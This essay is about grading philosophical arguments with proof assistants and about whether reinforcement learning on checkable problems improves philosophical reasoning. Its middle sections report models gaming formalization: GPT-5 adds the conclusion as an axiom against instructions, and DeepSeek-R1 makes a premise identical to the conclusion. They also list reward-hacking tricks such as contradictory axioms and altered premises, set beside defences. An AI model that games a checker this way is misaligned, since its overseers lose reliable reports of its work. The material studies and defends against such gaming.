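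The philosopher Gerald Massey argued in 1975 that finding one valid form is enough to show that an argument is valid, but showing that it is invalid would require ruling out every valid form, including forms nobody has thought of yet. He concluded that "our ability to prove validity totally eclipses our ability to show invalidity" (quoted in Bowles 1999, *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*). The one exception he allowed was an argument with true premises and a false conclusion, which anyone can recognise as invalid without logical theory.

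Unexpected forms do turn up. "Tom beats up Jerry in the attic" seems to describe a relation between two individuals and a place, $Habc$. If "Tom beats up Jerry" is a separate relation between two individuals, $Jab$, it doesn't follow. Donald Davidson proposed that such sentences are about events. In Brun's version, the sentence says that there is an event that is a beating up of Jerry by Tom and that happened in the attic:

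$$\exists x(Fabx \land Gcx).$$

Dropping the second half gives "Tom beats up Jerry", $\exists x\,Fabx$, so the inference is valid after all. Before Davidson, a careful logician might well have concluded that $Habc$ captured all of the sentence's structure.

Bowles rejects Massey's thesis and offers counterexamples. One, from Gary Iseminger, is "$p$ or not $p$, therefore $q$ and not $q$". Every argument of this form is invalid, since the premise must be true and the conclusion can't be. Bowles adds forms such as "Most $x$s are $y$s, therefore this $x$ is a $y$", where the premise ordinarily makes the conclusion only probable. These counterexamples refute the thesis as Massey stated it, but few philosophical arguments have such forms. Bowles also admits that some arguments of the "Most $x$s are $y$s" form are valid for special reasons. A grader would need a complete list of these exceptions,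 but Bowles says he doesn't know how many kinds there are.

Botting's more practical reply, in *A good argument that bad arguments are bad*, is that an invalid form doesn't prove an argument invalid but can still be a good reason to think it is. People ordinarily treat arguments this way, and it seems right. Baumgartner, however, argues that criteria like Brun's don't reliably identify even the valid arguments.

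A grader for prose should therefore treat "valid" and "invalid" differently. If people have approved a translation and the logic, a proof establishes that the argument is valid, but a countermodel establishes only that this translation is invalid. If a developer rewarded "invalid" whenever the prover found no proof, a model could earn the reward on most arguments by translating every sentence as a separate letter. It would be safer to ask for a concrete case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?* calls "since it rains, we won't go out" invalid because people can go out in the rain. Such a case is easy to understand, but a person still has to judge whether it is possible, because no kernel can.

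### A study of cheating in translation

When a language model writes both the translation and the proof, it can adjust one to suit the other. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested how often this happens. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both now more than a year old, 303 short reasoning problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean, write the conclusion as a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. If they could prove neither, they had to answer "uncertain". They could revise their work after an error message from Lean. Kim and colleagues ran each set-up three times.

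They count a translation as gaming if an error in it, intentional or not, makes a proof succeed where a faithful translation would have failed.

In the single-pass design, the model wrote everything at once. There were three versions of the instructions:

- The model chose its own answer.
- Kim and colleagues told it which answer to prove, or to report failure. Each problem ran once with "true" and once with "false" as the target.
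- The model also received a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

Lean accepted between 87% and 99% of this output. When the models chose their own answers, they said "uncertain" in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. When they were assigned an answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming, even with the hint.

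They also asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to examine 124 wrong answers from the single-pass runs. It judged 95 of the translations faithful and 29 unfaithful. But a valid proof from a faithful translation of consistent premises can't give a wrong answer, so in many of those 95 cases the dataset or the judge must be wrong. The hint seemed to have some effect. Opus judged 17 of 49 translations unfaithful with the hint, and 12 of 75 without it.

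In the two-stage design, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. It then received this text with instructions to fill in the proof and change nothing else. The results were worse, as the figures for FOLIO show.

| FOLIO problems | GPT-5, single pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, single pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output that Lean accepted (%) | 98.2 | 81.6 | 94.6 | 85.7 |
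| Correct answers among accepted output (%) | 85.3 | 69.9 | 86.6 | 76.4 |
| Correct among "true" and "false" answers (%) | 93.8 | 70.5 | 93.9 | 78.2 |

Across both datasets, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 two-stage runs, despite the instructions. Kim and colleagues set aside two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the other 105, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was common knowledge, in 13 it was something invented, and in 12 it created a contradiction. GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly as a last resort. On problems where it added an axiom in some runs but not others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in the rest.

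DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at the second stage. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, where they are harder to detect. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A faithful proof needs another premise to connect Tokyo with those games. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the first premise so that it was identical to the conclusion, although it had noted in its written reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The judge missed this error and another from a single-pass run, in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

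In the medals problem, GPT-5 distinguished the city from the games, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the result, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain", apparently because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. The low rate of gaming is not very reassuring, because Kim and colleagues only prompted the models. If a developer had trained GPT-5 using Lean's verdict as the reward, the added axiom would have earned full reward and the honest answer would have earned nothing extra.

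### Mistakes by specialists

People who know a text well also mistranslate it. The Formal Atlas, which Chatzikyriakidis and Talman presented in November 2026, collects theories of meaning from linguistics and philosophy and encodes some of them in Rocq. The first encoding of Montague's 1973 paper, one of its main cases, got two clauses wrong. It gave intransitive verbs such as "runs" one layer of meaning too many, so sentences needed extra operators to remove it. It also defined "necessarily" as "in all possible worlds at the present time", whereas Montague's definition covers other times too. A statement true in every world today but false in some world tomorrow would have counted as necessary.

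Rocq accepted the proofs in both cases, and Chatzikyriakidis and Talman noticed the errors only when they compared the code with Montague's paper. The corrected version and a related package now contain 668 statements that Rocq has checked, but the two researchers still think the sources need independent human review.

Faithfulness can also mean preserving the author's mistakes. The later encoding showed that Montague's rules, taken literally, can't generate two of the examples in his own paper. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman recorded their amendment separately, so readers can distinguish it from what Montague wrote. A grader that compared only the final theorems would miss this difference.

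Philosophical texts are often much less explicit than Montague's. The Atlas includes a formal account inspired by an essay by Jacques Derrida about how quotation can change what words do. It proves that a phrase can appear in infinitely many quotations without changing its effect. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman say that this result concerns the syntax they added, that it doesn't formalize Derrida's own thesis, and that other interpretations are possible. A checker can't supply these caveats, and a summary that omitted them would misrepresent a limited theorem as a refutation of Derrida.

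### Judging a translation without an answer key

If no approved translation exists, a program needs another way to measure faithfulness. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) distinguishes whether a sentence and a formula mean the same thing from the computable test used in its place. Training would reward passing the test, so the reward would be wrong wherever the test gives the wrong answer about meaning.

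Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, break the test into four checks: whether every symbol stands for something in the source or in a standard library, whether each formula has the same meaning as its sentence, whether the translation includes every claim, and whether the conclusion follows. A language model carries out these checks with some help from the prover. They also add four technical checks on the code. If a translation fails, the system revises it, up to five times.

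On e-SNLI, a dataset of everyday inferences, the prover accepted 99.7% of the final translations, but only about 63% of the answers were both accepted and rated faithful by a separate judge. In undergraduate mathematics, the figures were 91.4% and about 76%. The 63% and 76% may be too high, because human annotators found that the judge missed 72% of the unfaithful mathematical translations they examined and 39% of the everyday ones.

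The check that compares each formula with its sentence was also uneven. It missed 73% of the errors in undergraduate mathematics, 25% in everyday inferences and only 10% in competition mathematics. The check for missing claims wrongly rejected nearly half of the correct everyday translations. Xu and colleagues prove how such errors affect the result. Let $w$ be the share of problems that end with a wrong translation that passes, and $c$ the share that end with a correct one. If someone adds a check that misses a fraction $m$ of the wrong translations and rejects a fraction $f$ of the correct ones, the new share $w'$ satisfies

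$$m\,w \;\le\; w' \;\le\; w + c\,f,$$

provided that the sequence of revisions stays the same. With $w = 10\%$, $c = 60\%$, $m = 25\%$ and $f = 7\%$, the new share is between 2.5% and 14.2%. It can rise because a rejected correct translation goes back for revision, and a later, worse version may pass.

This happened in one everyday problem, where a revision added the premise that someone was human. The premise was plausible but not in the text, and the judge accepted it. The system also keeps any revision that gets closer to passing the prover, even if the judges flag a change in meaning. Xu and colleagues traced five cases in Lean where a faithful translation became unfaithful, and this rule explained three of them. In two, the system overrode a warning from the judges. Xu and colleagues used their checks only to revise translations, and suggest training on them as future work. Training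 would be a harder test, since a model would have thousands of attempts to find errors that the judges miss.

A correct translation of the premises and conclusion may still leave out the author's reasoning. Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by assuming the opposite and deriving an absurdity. Lean will also accept a one-step proof that flips the triangle over, which isn't Euclid's argument. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, require five things of a faithful formal proof:

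| Condition | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The segments of the prose proof, put together in order, give the whole text | Program |
| Each segment makes exactly one claim | Human expert |
| The translation of each claim and its assumptions is faithful | Human expert |
| The formal steps follow the order of the prose | Program |
| The formal proof uses each cited result before the step that relies on it | Program |

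When Mao and colleagues' system can't prove a step, it tries to prove the step's negation or find a counterexample. In the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, it found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translated text. Such a grader could reward a model for finding the weak step in a philosopher's argument, which is more useful than only judging the argument invalid. But Mao and colleagues started with formal statements of the theorems and a set of axioms for geometry, and nobody has written either for most philosophical texts.

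### Defences against cheating

Training can teach a model to exploit any flaw in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. The altered free-will argument, with premises $D \to \neg A$, $A \to R$ and $D$ and conclusion $\neg R$, is invalid, but a model that writes its own axioms can still get Lean to accept a proof. It can add $A$, which contradicts the other premises, so that anything follows. It can also add the conclusion, $\neg R$, as an axiom, or replace the second premise with its converse, $R \to A$.

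| Defence | Contradiction ($A$ added) | Conclusion as axiom ($\neg R$ added) | Altered premise ($R \to A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the axioms are consistent | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Fixing the premises in advance | Caught | Caught | Caught, unless the fixed version contains the error |
| Asking for proofs of $\neg R$ and of $R$ in separate runs | Caught | Caught if the model cheats both times | Missed |
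| Comparing independent translations | Caught, unless both add it | Caught, unless both add it | Caught, unless both reverse it |

A model finder can check consistency, but it will miss the last two tricks because both leave the formulas consistent. It can also fail on axioms that hold only in infinite models. Some source texts are themselves inconsistent. The premises of seven FOLIO problems contradict each other, for example by stating that James works in the lab and later that he doesn't. Rejecting every inconsistent translation would also penalize a correct translation of Gödel's 1970 axioms. Withholding reward for theorems proved from inconsistent axioms is enough.

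Fixing the premises would have blocked all of GPT-5's added axioms if the grader had pasted the proof into its own file instead of asking the model not to change anything. Fixed premises would not have corrected DeepSeek-R1's version of the medals problem, because the error was in the text that the second stage took as fixed. A model that always receives its premises in symbols also gets no practice at translating.

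Asking a model to prove both a claim and its negation can catch it producing proofs of whatever it is asked to prove. In Kim and colleagues' single-pass runs, this test flagged at most 4 FOLIO problems for either model, after they removed the faulty ones, and between 3 and 11 Multi-LogiEval problems. The test can also raise false alarms when a question is ambiguous. One question reads "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?", which could mean "if Alex got sunburnt, it was sunny" or "Alex got sunburnt and it was sunny". The facts imply that it was sunny and that Alex didn't get burnt, so a model could correctly prove the first reading and disprove the second. The test will usually miss a translation that reverses an if-then statement, because that error tends to help only one of the two proofs.

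Comparing independent translations can catch careless errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, the premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated as a claim about someone in one run and about everyone in another. A prover can show that these aren't equivalent, but only if the translators use the same vocabulary, since it can't determine that one translator's "Adores" should have been another's "Designed". It would also flag the two translations of De Morgan's conclusion as different, though both are legitimate. Comparison also misses mistakes that translators share. Two translators could easily both reverse a conditional, for example, since this is among the errors found in an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students.

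Human review can catch all of these, but it is slow. Of the 230 entries in the Formal Atlas, 43 have links to Rocq files. Reviewers also have to decide what an author left unsaid. Someone who says "since it rains, we won't go out" probably assumes that they don't go out in the rain, and a good translation might add this premise. A grader that forbids all such additions will fail many reasonable arguments, but if it allows any addition, a model can make every argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". Mao and colleagues consider complete faithfulness impossible because a formal proof has to fill gaps that the prose leaves open. Readers can usually agree on how to fill these gaps in geometry, but in philosophy the missing premise is often the one that people disagree about.

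## Whether training on checkable problems improves answers to uncheckable ones

No program can judge whether a philosopher's missing premise is true, so developers who want models to get better at such judgements with verifiable reward have to rely on transfer. The hypothesis is that training on the formal parts of philosophy also improves philosophical work that no program can grade. Let $Q(m)$ be the average mark that good philosophers would give to a model $m$ for such work. Write $m_0$ for the model before training, $m_F$ for the model after training on formal philosophy, and $m_M$ for the model after the same amount of training on mathematics. The hypothesis is that

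$$Q(m_F) > Q(m_0).$$

A stronger version adds that $Q(m_F) > Q(m_M)$. Unless this is true, developers have little reason to build checkers for philosophy, since they already have plenty of mathematics problems.

### Three routes from proofs to essays

Training on checkable problems can most directly improve answers to uncheckable ones by making a model better at derivation. An essay on free will contains dozens of small inferences, and a model that gets more of them right will write a better essay even if it chooses its premises no better than before.

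The evidence for this route is mixed, because models often fail to combine skills that they have learned separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, often scoring above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the model had already seen worked examples with two parts. An earlier study, however, found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks such as writing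 proofs. Developers should therefore train models on whole arguments and not only single inferences.

Training on checkable problems may also teach useful habits, such as testing a claim against a difficult case or going back after a mistake. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate a stronger model's puzzle solutions. It then proposed hypotheses and backtracked more often, including on hard mathematics problems, although it had trained only on puzzles. It is less clear that these habits would help with philosophy. A wrong guess in a puzzle soon leads to a contradiction, so the solver knows to go back, but an essay can rest on a false premise without ever reaching a contradiction.

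The third route is better judgement of premises, which would matter most. A model that has seen many plausible axioms lead to contradictions or to modal collapse might become more careful about which ones it accepts. But a checker doesn't reward true premises, so any such care would be a by-product.

### From mathematics to conversation

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest available test of the hypothesis. Yin, Fu and colleagues point out that training with a checker usually differs from training with a reward model in both the questions and the reward. To separate the two, they trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific), or open-ended chat requests. The reward depended either on whether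 the final answer matched a reference answer or on a reward model's score for the whole response. For the questions from many subjects, a small neural network compared the answers, so that reward was not strictly verifiable.

They measured conversation with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The scores are win rates, and AlpacaEval's are corrected for length.

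| Prompts | Reward | MATH 500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Correct answer | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
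| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a checker raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, but training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2. Conversation therefore seems to improve most when the training rewards good conversation. The two kinds of training gave almost the same score on MATH 500, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, so mathematics seems to improve with almost any training of this kind.

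Even the rise to 29.9 probably has less to do with reasoning than it seems. The starting model had never learned to answer questions, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Most of the gain came in the first five passes through the problems, which raised the score to 27.2. Ten more passes raised it to 29.9. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already answered questions properly, and the checker added very little. Training on mathematics with a checker raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while training on chat prompts with a reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9.

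The advantage of chat training over mathematics training held in three further checks. With a model of 8 billion parameters, chat training with a reward model scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval, and mathematics training with a checker scored 35.6. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order, with the mathematics-trained model falling from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat-trained model from 61.2 to 21.9. The chat-trained model wrote longer responses, but it still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 after a correction for length and formatting.

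Developers can also use both rewards one after the other. Training first on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with a reward model gave scores of 83.2 on MATH 500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

Conversation ratings are a weak proxy for the quality of philosophical answers. Most requests to a chatbot call for a clear, helpful response, which a judge can recognise quickly. A good response to "Which moral theory is correct?" may have to explain why the question has no settled answer, and a judge may prefer a confident essay with a subtle mistake. The judge is also a language model with philosophical weaknesses. These results therefore show that training with a checker can improve responses the checker never graded, but not that it improves judgement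 of premises.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%, though more than half of the gain came from one reading-comprehension test on which the starting model had scored only 10%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions lowered the average to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on the style of the solutions. This is some reason to reward a model for its own proofs in formal philosophy rather than train it to copy someone else's.

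### Why philosophy might need its own training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked which subjects benefit from training in other subjects. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with automatic rewards, covering mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and reading tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested them on all six.

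Models improved at mathematics, code and science whichever subject they trained on, but they improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on those subjects. For example, three existing models of the smaller size, trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less on zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. A model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with scores on a logic test of about 97% after training on logic and roughly 30% after training on mathematics or science.

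Cheng and colleagues suggest that models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science before this training starts, so almost any practice brings out abilities they already have. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, practice in other subjects may or may not improve answers in philosophy. Models' training data includes many philosophical essays, but, as Dai pointed out, philosophy makes up a small share of it. Training on those essays may also give a model the style of philosophy without much of the skill.

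Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems for training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on a mixture of all six subjects did about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better. Formal philosophy may therefore be more useful as part of a mixture than on its own.

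If philosophy does need its own training, a developer could try to extend automatic rewards to prose. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, do this without a separate checker. They let the model reason, replace its final answer with a reference answer, and measure the average probability $r$ that the model gives to each part of that answer. They then subtract $r'$, the same average without the reasoning:

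$$\hat{r} = r - r', \quad \text{kept between 0 and 1}.$$

One training method rewards reasoning that makes the model more likely to write the reference answer. On four tests outside pure mathematics, a model trained this way averaged 56.1%, compared with 54.7% for one trained with a rule-based checker. But the method needs a reference answer, and disputed questions have none. If a developer supplied "determinism is compatible with moral responsibility", the model would earn reward for whatever reasoning made it most likely to write that sentence. The method is better suited to questions with agreed answers, such as what Descartes concludes from the possibility that he is dreaming.

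### Does the training narrow a model's ideas?

Training with a checker could also make a model worse at philosophy by leaving it with fewer ideas. Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving six of them and no chance of solving the other four. Its average success rate on the first attempt has risen from 5% to 54%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve nearly all ten and the trained model only six.

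*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. Trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts per problem. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems it rarely got right. For 24 of these, they found at least one attempt whose reasoning was correct throughout. They concluded that the training makes a model's existing solutions more likely but adds no new ones.

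*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that the measure rewards guessing when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses per problem would "solve" about 63% of the problems. Cheng and colleagues found that the pattern also depends on the task and model size. On AIME 2024, their smaller base model caught up with its trained version after 64 attempts, but the larger one never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead.

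In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on a task in which they could inspect every step. The model first learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, with too little space to write out every step of the harder problems. It was rewarded only for giving the right final letter in the right format. During training it began to use valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts levelled off early, because it also copied the invalid steps in them.

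Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. This is good evidence that training with a checker can create new procedures, but these procedures combined old steps, which supports the derivation route. Splitting "could have acted otherwise" into two meanings, as some compatibilists do, isn't a combination of inference steps.

A model can also gain some abilities while losing others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked a model over 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its first-attempt score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some new problems early on, but lost the ability to solve others. Chen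 and colleagues attribute the losses to continued practice on problems the model could already solve. When they trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), the most careful statistical study so far, re-examined nine public models and found only one convincing crossover, in which the trained model leads when given few attempts but falls behind its base model when given many. That result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Length limits had distorted some comparisons. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one base model was cut off in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. With four times as much space and 1,060 new problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion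 parameters fell behind their base model, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. Yang also trained four versions of another small model, and all of them fell behind it after about 200 attempts.

The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. In one comparison, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, it kept giving the same wrong answer. Most of these problems remained unsolved even when Yang gave the model a long stretch of correct reasoning to start from. A checker can reveal this in mathematics, but a model that settled on a bad argument about free will in the same way would seem to have a firm opinion.

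Theory doesn't settle the dispute either. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training of this kind can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at both one and 32 attempts when reinforcement learning starts from an early version of a model. Thirty-two attempts may be too few to reveal a loss, since Yang's models fell behind only after about 200 attempts. Narrowing seems to occur in some small models, but it seems limited and partly avoidable.

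All these studies count correct answers, whereas a philosopher would want to know how many different arguments a model can produce. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras come closer to measuring this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They generated 16 responses to each prompt with versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The figures are averages over 15 tasks, given as percentages of the base model's diversity.

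| Version | Change from imitating examples | Change from preference training | Change from verifiable reward | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss of diversity came from imitation. The Think version had copied the reasoning of only two other models, and it lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Training with verifiable reward alone preserved nearly all the diversity. But that version's stories were no better than the base model's, so it may have stayed diverse partly because its writing had hardly changed. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the Think version's answers on PRISM still contradicted each other, and they could not tell whether this reflected a range of views or confusion.

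### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

Carl Shulman has proposed using checkable questions to select among AIs. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the evidence less well. Developers would test which approach does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put philosophical questions to the AIs that use it.

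Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan but gives two reasons why it might fail. First, good reasoning in science may differ from good reasoning in philosophy. A preference for simplicity works well in physics, but in ethics it would favour a theory with one principle over a theory with several, and morality may not be simple. Second, an AI may need the right starting intuitions, and selection by results might not supply them. An AI that answers 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem and one that answers 1/2 can make identical forecasts about elections and the weather, so selecting for accurate forecasts would not favour either one.

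In reply, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that training an AI to superintelligence may also give it generally accurate intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI might not share this bias. Developers could also combine the views of several successful AIs so their individual errors matter less. If even this plan failed, Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to see how anyone could be sure that an AI's philosophical answers were right.

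The reply works for errors that also damage forecasts, as neglect of scale probably does. It doesn't help with intuitions that make no difference to any checkable answer, such as intuitions about whether we can wrong the dead. Developers could add philosophical cases where nearly everyone agrees, or examine directly whether an approach to reasoning seems sensible. Both require people to make philosophical judgements first, so the record would no longer be the only test.

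### The case for an earlier checkpoint

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* considers the opposite hypothesis, that heavy training with verifiable reward damages open-ended thinking. If so, the best model for philosophy may be a checkpoint saved earlier in training. The essay suggests that heavy training may leave the model with fewer ideas, make its writing formulaic and full of jargon, and stop it from admitting uncertainty, because "I don't know" usually earns no more than a wrong answer.

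The evidence on how models handle uncertainty comes from factual questions. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. Nobody seems to have measured whether more training on checkable problems makes models treat open philosophical questions as settled. A reward like Sun and Meel's might reduce the problem, but it wouldn't teach a model to say that a question is confused.

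The results on Olmo 3 count against part of the idea. If most diversity disappears when a model is trained to imitate examples, a checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning would already have lost it. The essay acknowledges that narrowing occurs at several stages, and that even early checkpoints are often trained on text written by models trained with verifiable reward. It also acknowledges that this training helps a model keep a long argument coherent and check its steps. One suggestion is therefore to use one model to generate ideas and another to look for flaws in them.

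The essay is tentative, and its author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on philosophical work. None of the studies in this section graded philosophical essays. Olmo 3's responses about contested values come closest, but Karouzos and colleagues mainly measured how much those responses varied. The experiment with Kimi K2.6 showed that such training can change a model's philosophical opinions, which is different from improving its reasons for them.

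### An experiment with philosophers as graders

A direct test would start from an open model that already answers questions. With a base model like the one Yin and colleagues used, learning to follow basic instructions could easily be mistaken for transfer. One copy would train on formal philosophy, including proofs, countermodels, decision theory and anthropic probability, a second would train on mathematics, and a third would get no further training. The two trained copies would get the same number of problems and training steps, and the starting model would solve both sets of problems equally often. Each kind of training should run at least three times, because chance alone can shift the results. When Yin and colleagues repeated one run, the score on a set of graduate-level science questions changed by 4 points.

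The test questions would come from areas the formal training exercises didn't cover, such as personal identity or the philosophy of art. Some would ask for an essay, some would ask for the weakest premise of a published argument, and some would contain a false assumption for the model to notice. Philosophers would compare two responses to the same question without knowing which model wrote which. The responses would need to be similar in length and plainly formatted, so that style didn't reveal the source.

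For each pair, the philosophers would say which response draws its conclusions more carefully, which handles objections and its own mistakes better, and which defends its premises better. These questions correspond roughly to the three routes. Graders might favour conclusions they already agree with, so the panel should include people with opposing views, and the organisers should check whether graders' own positions predict their verdicts. The organisers could also insert invalid steps into some responses to measure how often graders notice them.

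If philosophers truly prefer one model's responses 60% of the time, about 190 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 780. At 20 minutes each, those would take 260 hours, which is expensive but feasible. Using a different question for each comparison would be best, since Yang found that adding problems improves precision much more than adding attempts at the same problems.

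If the model trained on formal philosophy beat the untrained copy but only tied with the one trained on mathematics, there would be little reason to build special checkers for philosophy. If it beat the mathematics model only at drawing conclusions, that would support the derivation route. Better-defended premises would be the most important and most surprising result. If both trained models did worse than the untrained copy, that would support the checkpoint hypothesis, and copies saved throughout training would show when the decline began. The philosophers could also count the distinct arguments in 16 responses to the same question, which would measure narrowing more directly than pass@k does.

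The main practical difficulty is choosing the model's size. Small models are cheap to train, but their essays may be too weak for philosophers to tell apart reliably. Grading a larger model's essays would be more informative, but repeating every run three times would cost much more.

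## What a checker leaves undecided

Philosophers would have to judge the premises in such an experiment, because a proof only connects premises with a conclusion. People can reason along that connection in either direction. Take a sceptical argument:

1. If you can't rule out that you are dreaming, you don't know that you have hands.
2. You can't rule out that you are dreaming.
3. Therefore, you don't know that you have hands.

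The argument is valid, and a sceptic accepts the conclusion. The philosopher G. E. Moore was more certain that he had hands than of any premise a sceptic could offer. Someone who agrees with Moore denies the conclusion and, with equal validity, infers that at least one premise is false. The proof only rules out accepting both premises while denying the conclusion.

Something similar holds for degrees of belief. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability, and they give the premises of a valid argument credences $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, their credence in the conclusion $C$ must satisfy

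$$P(C) \ge 1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i).$$

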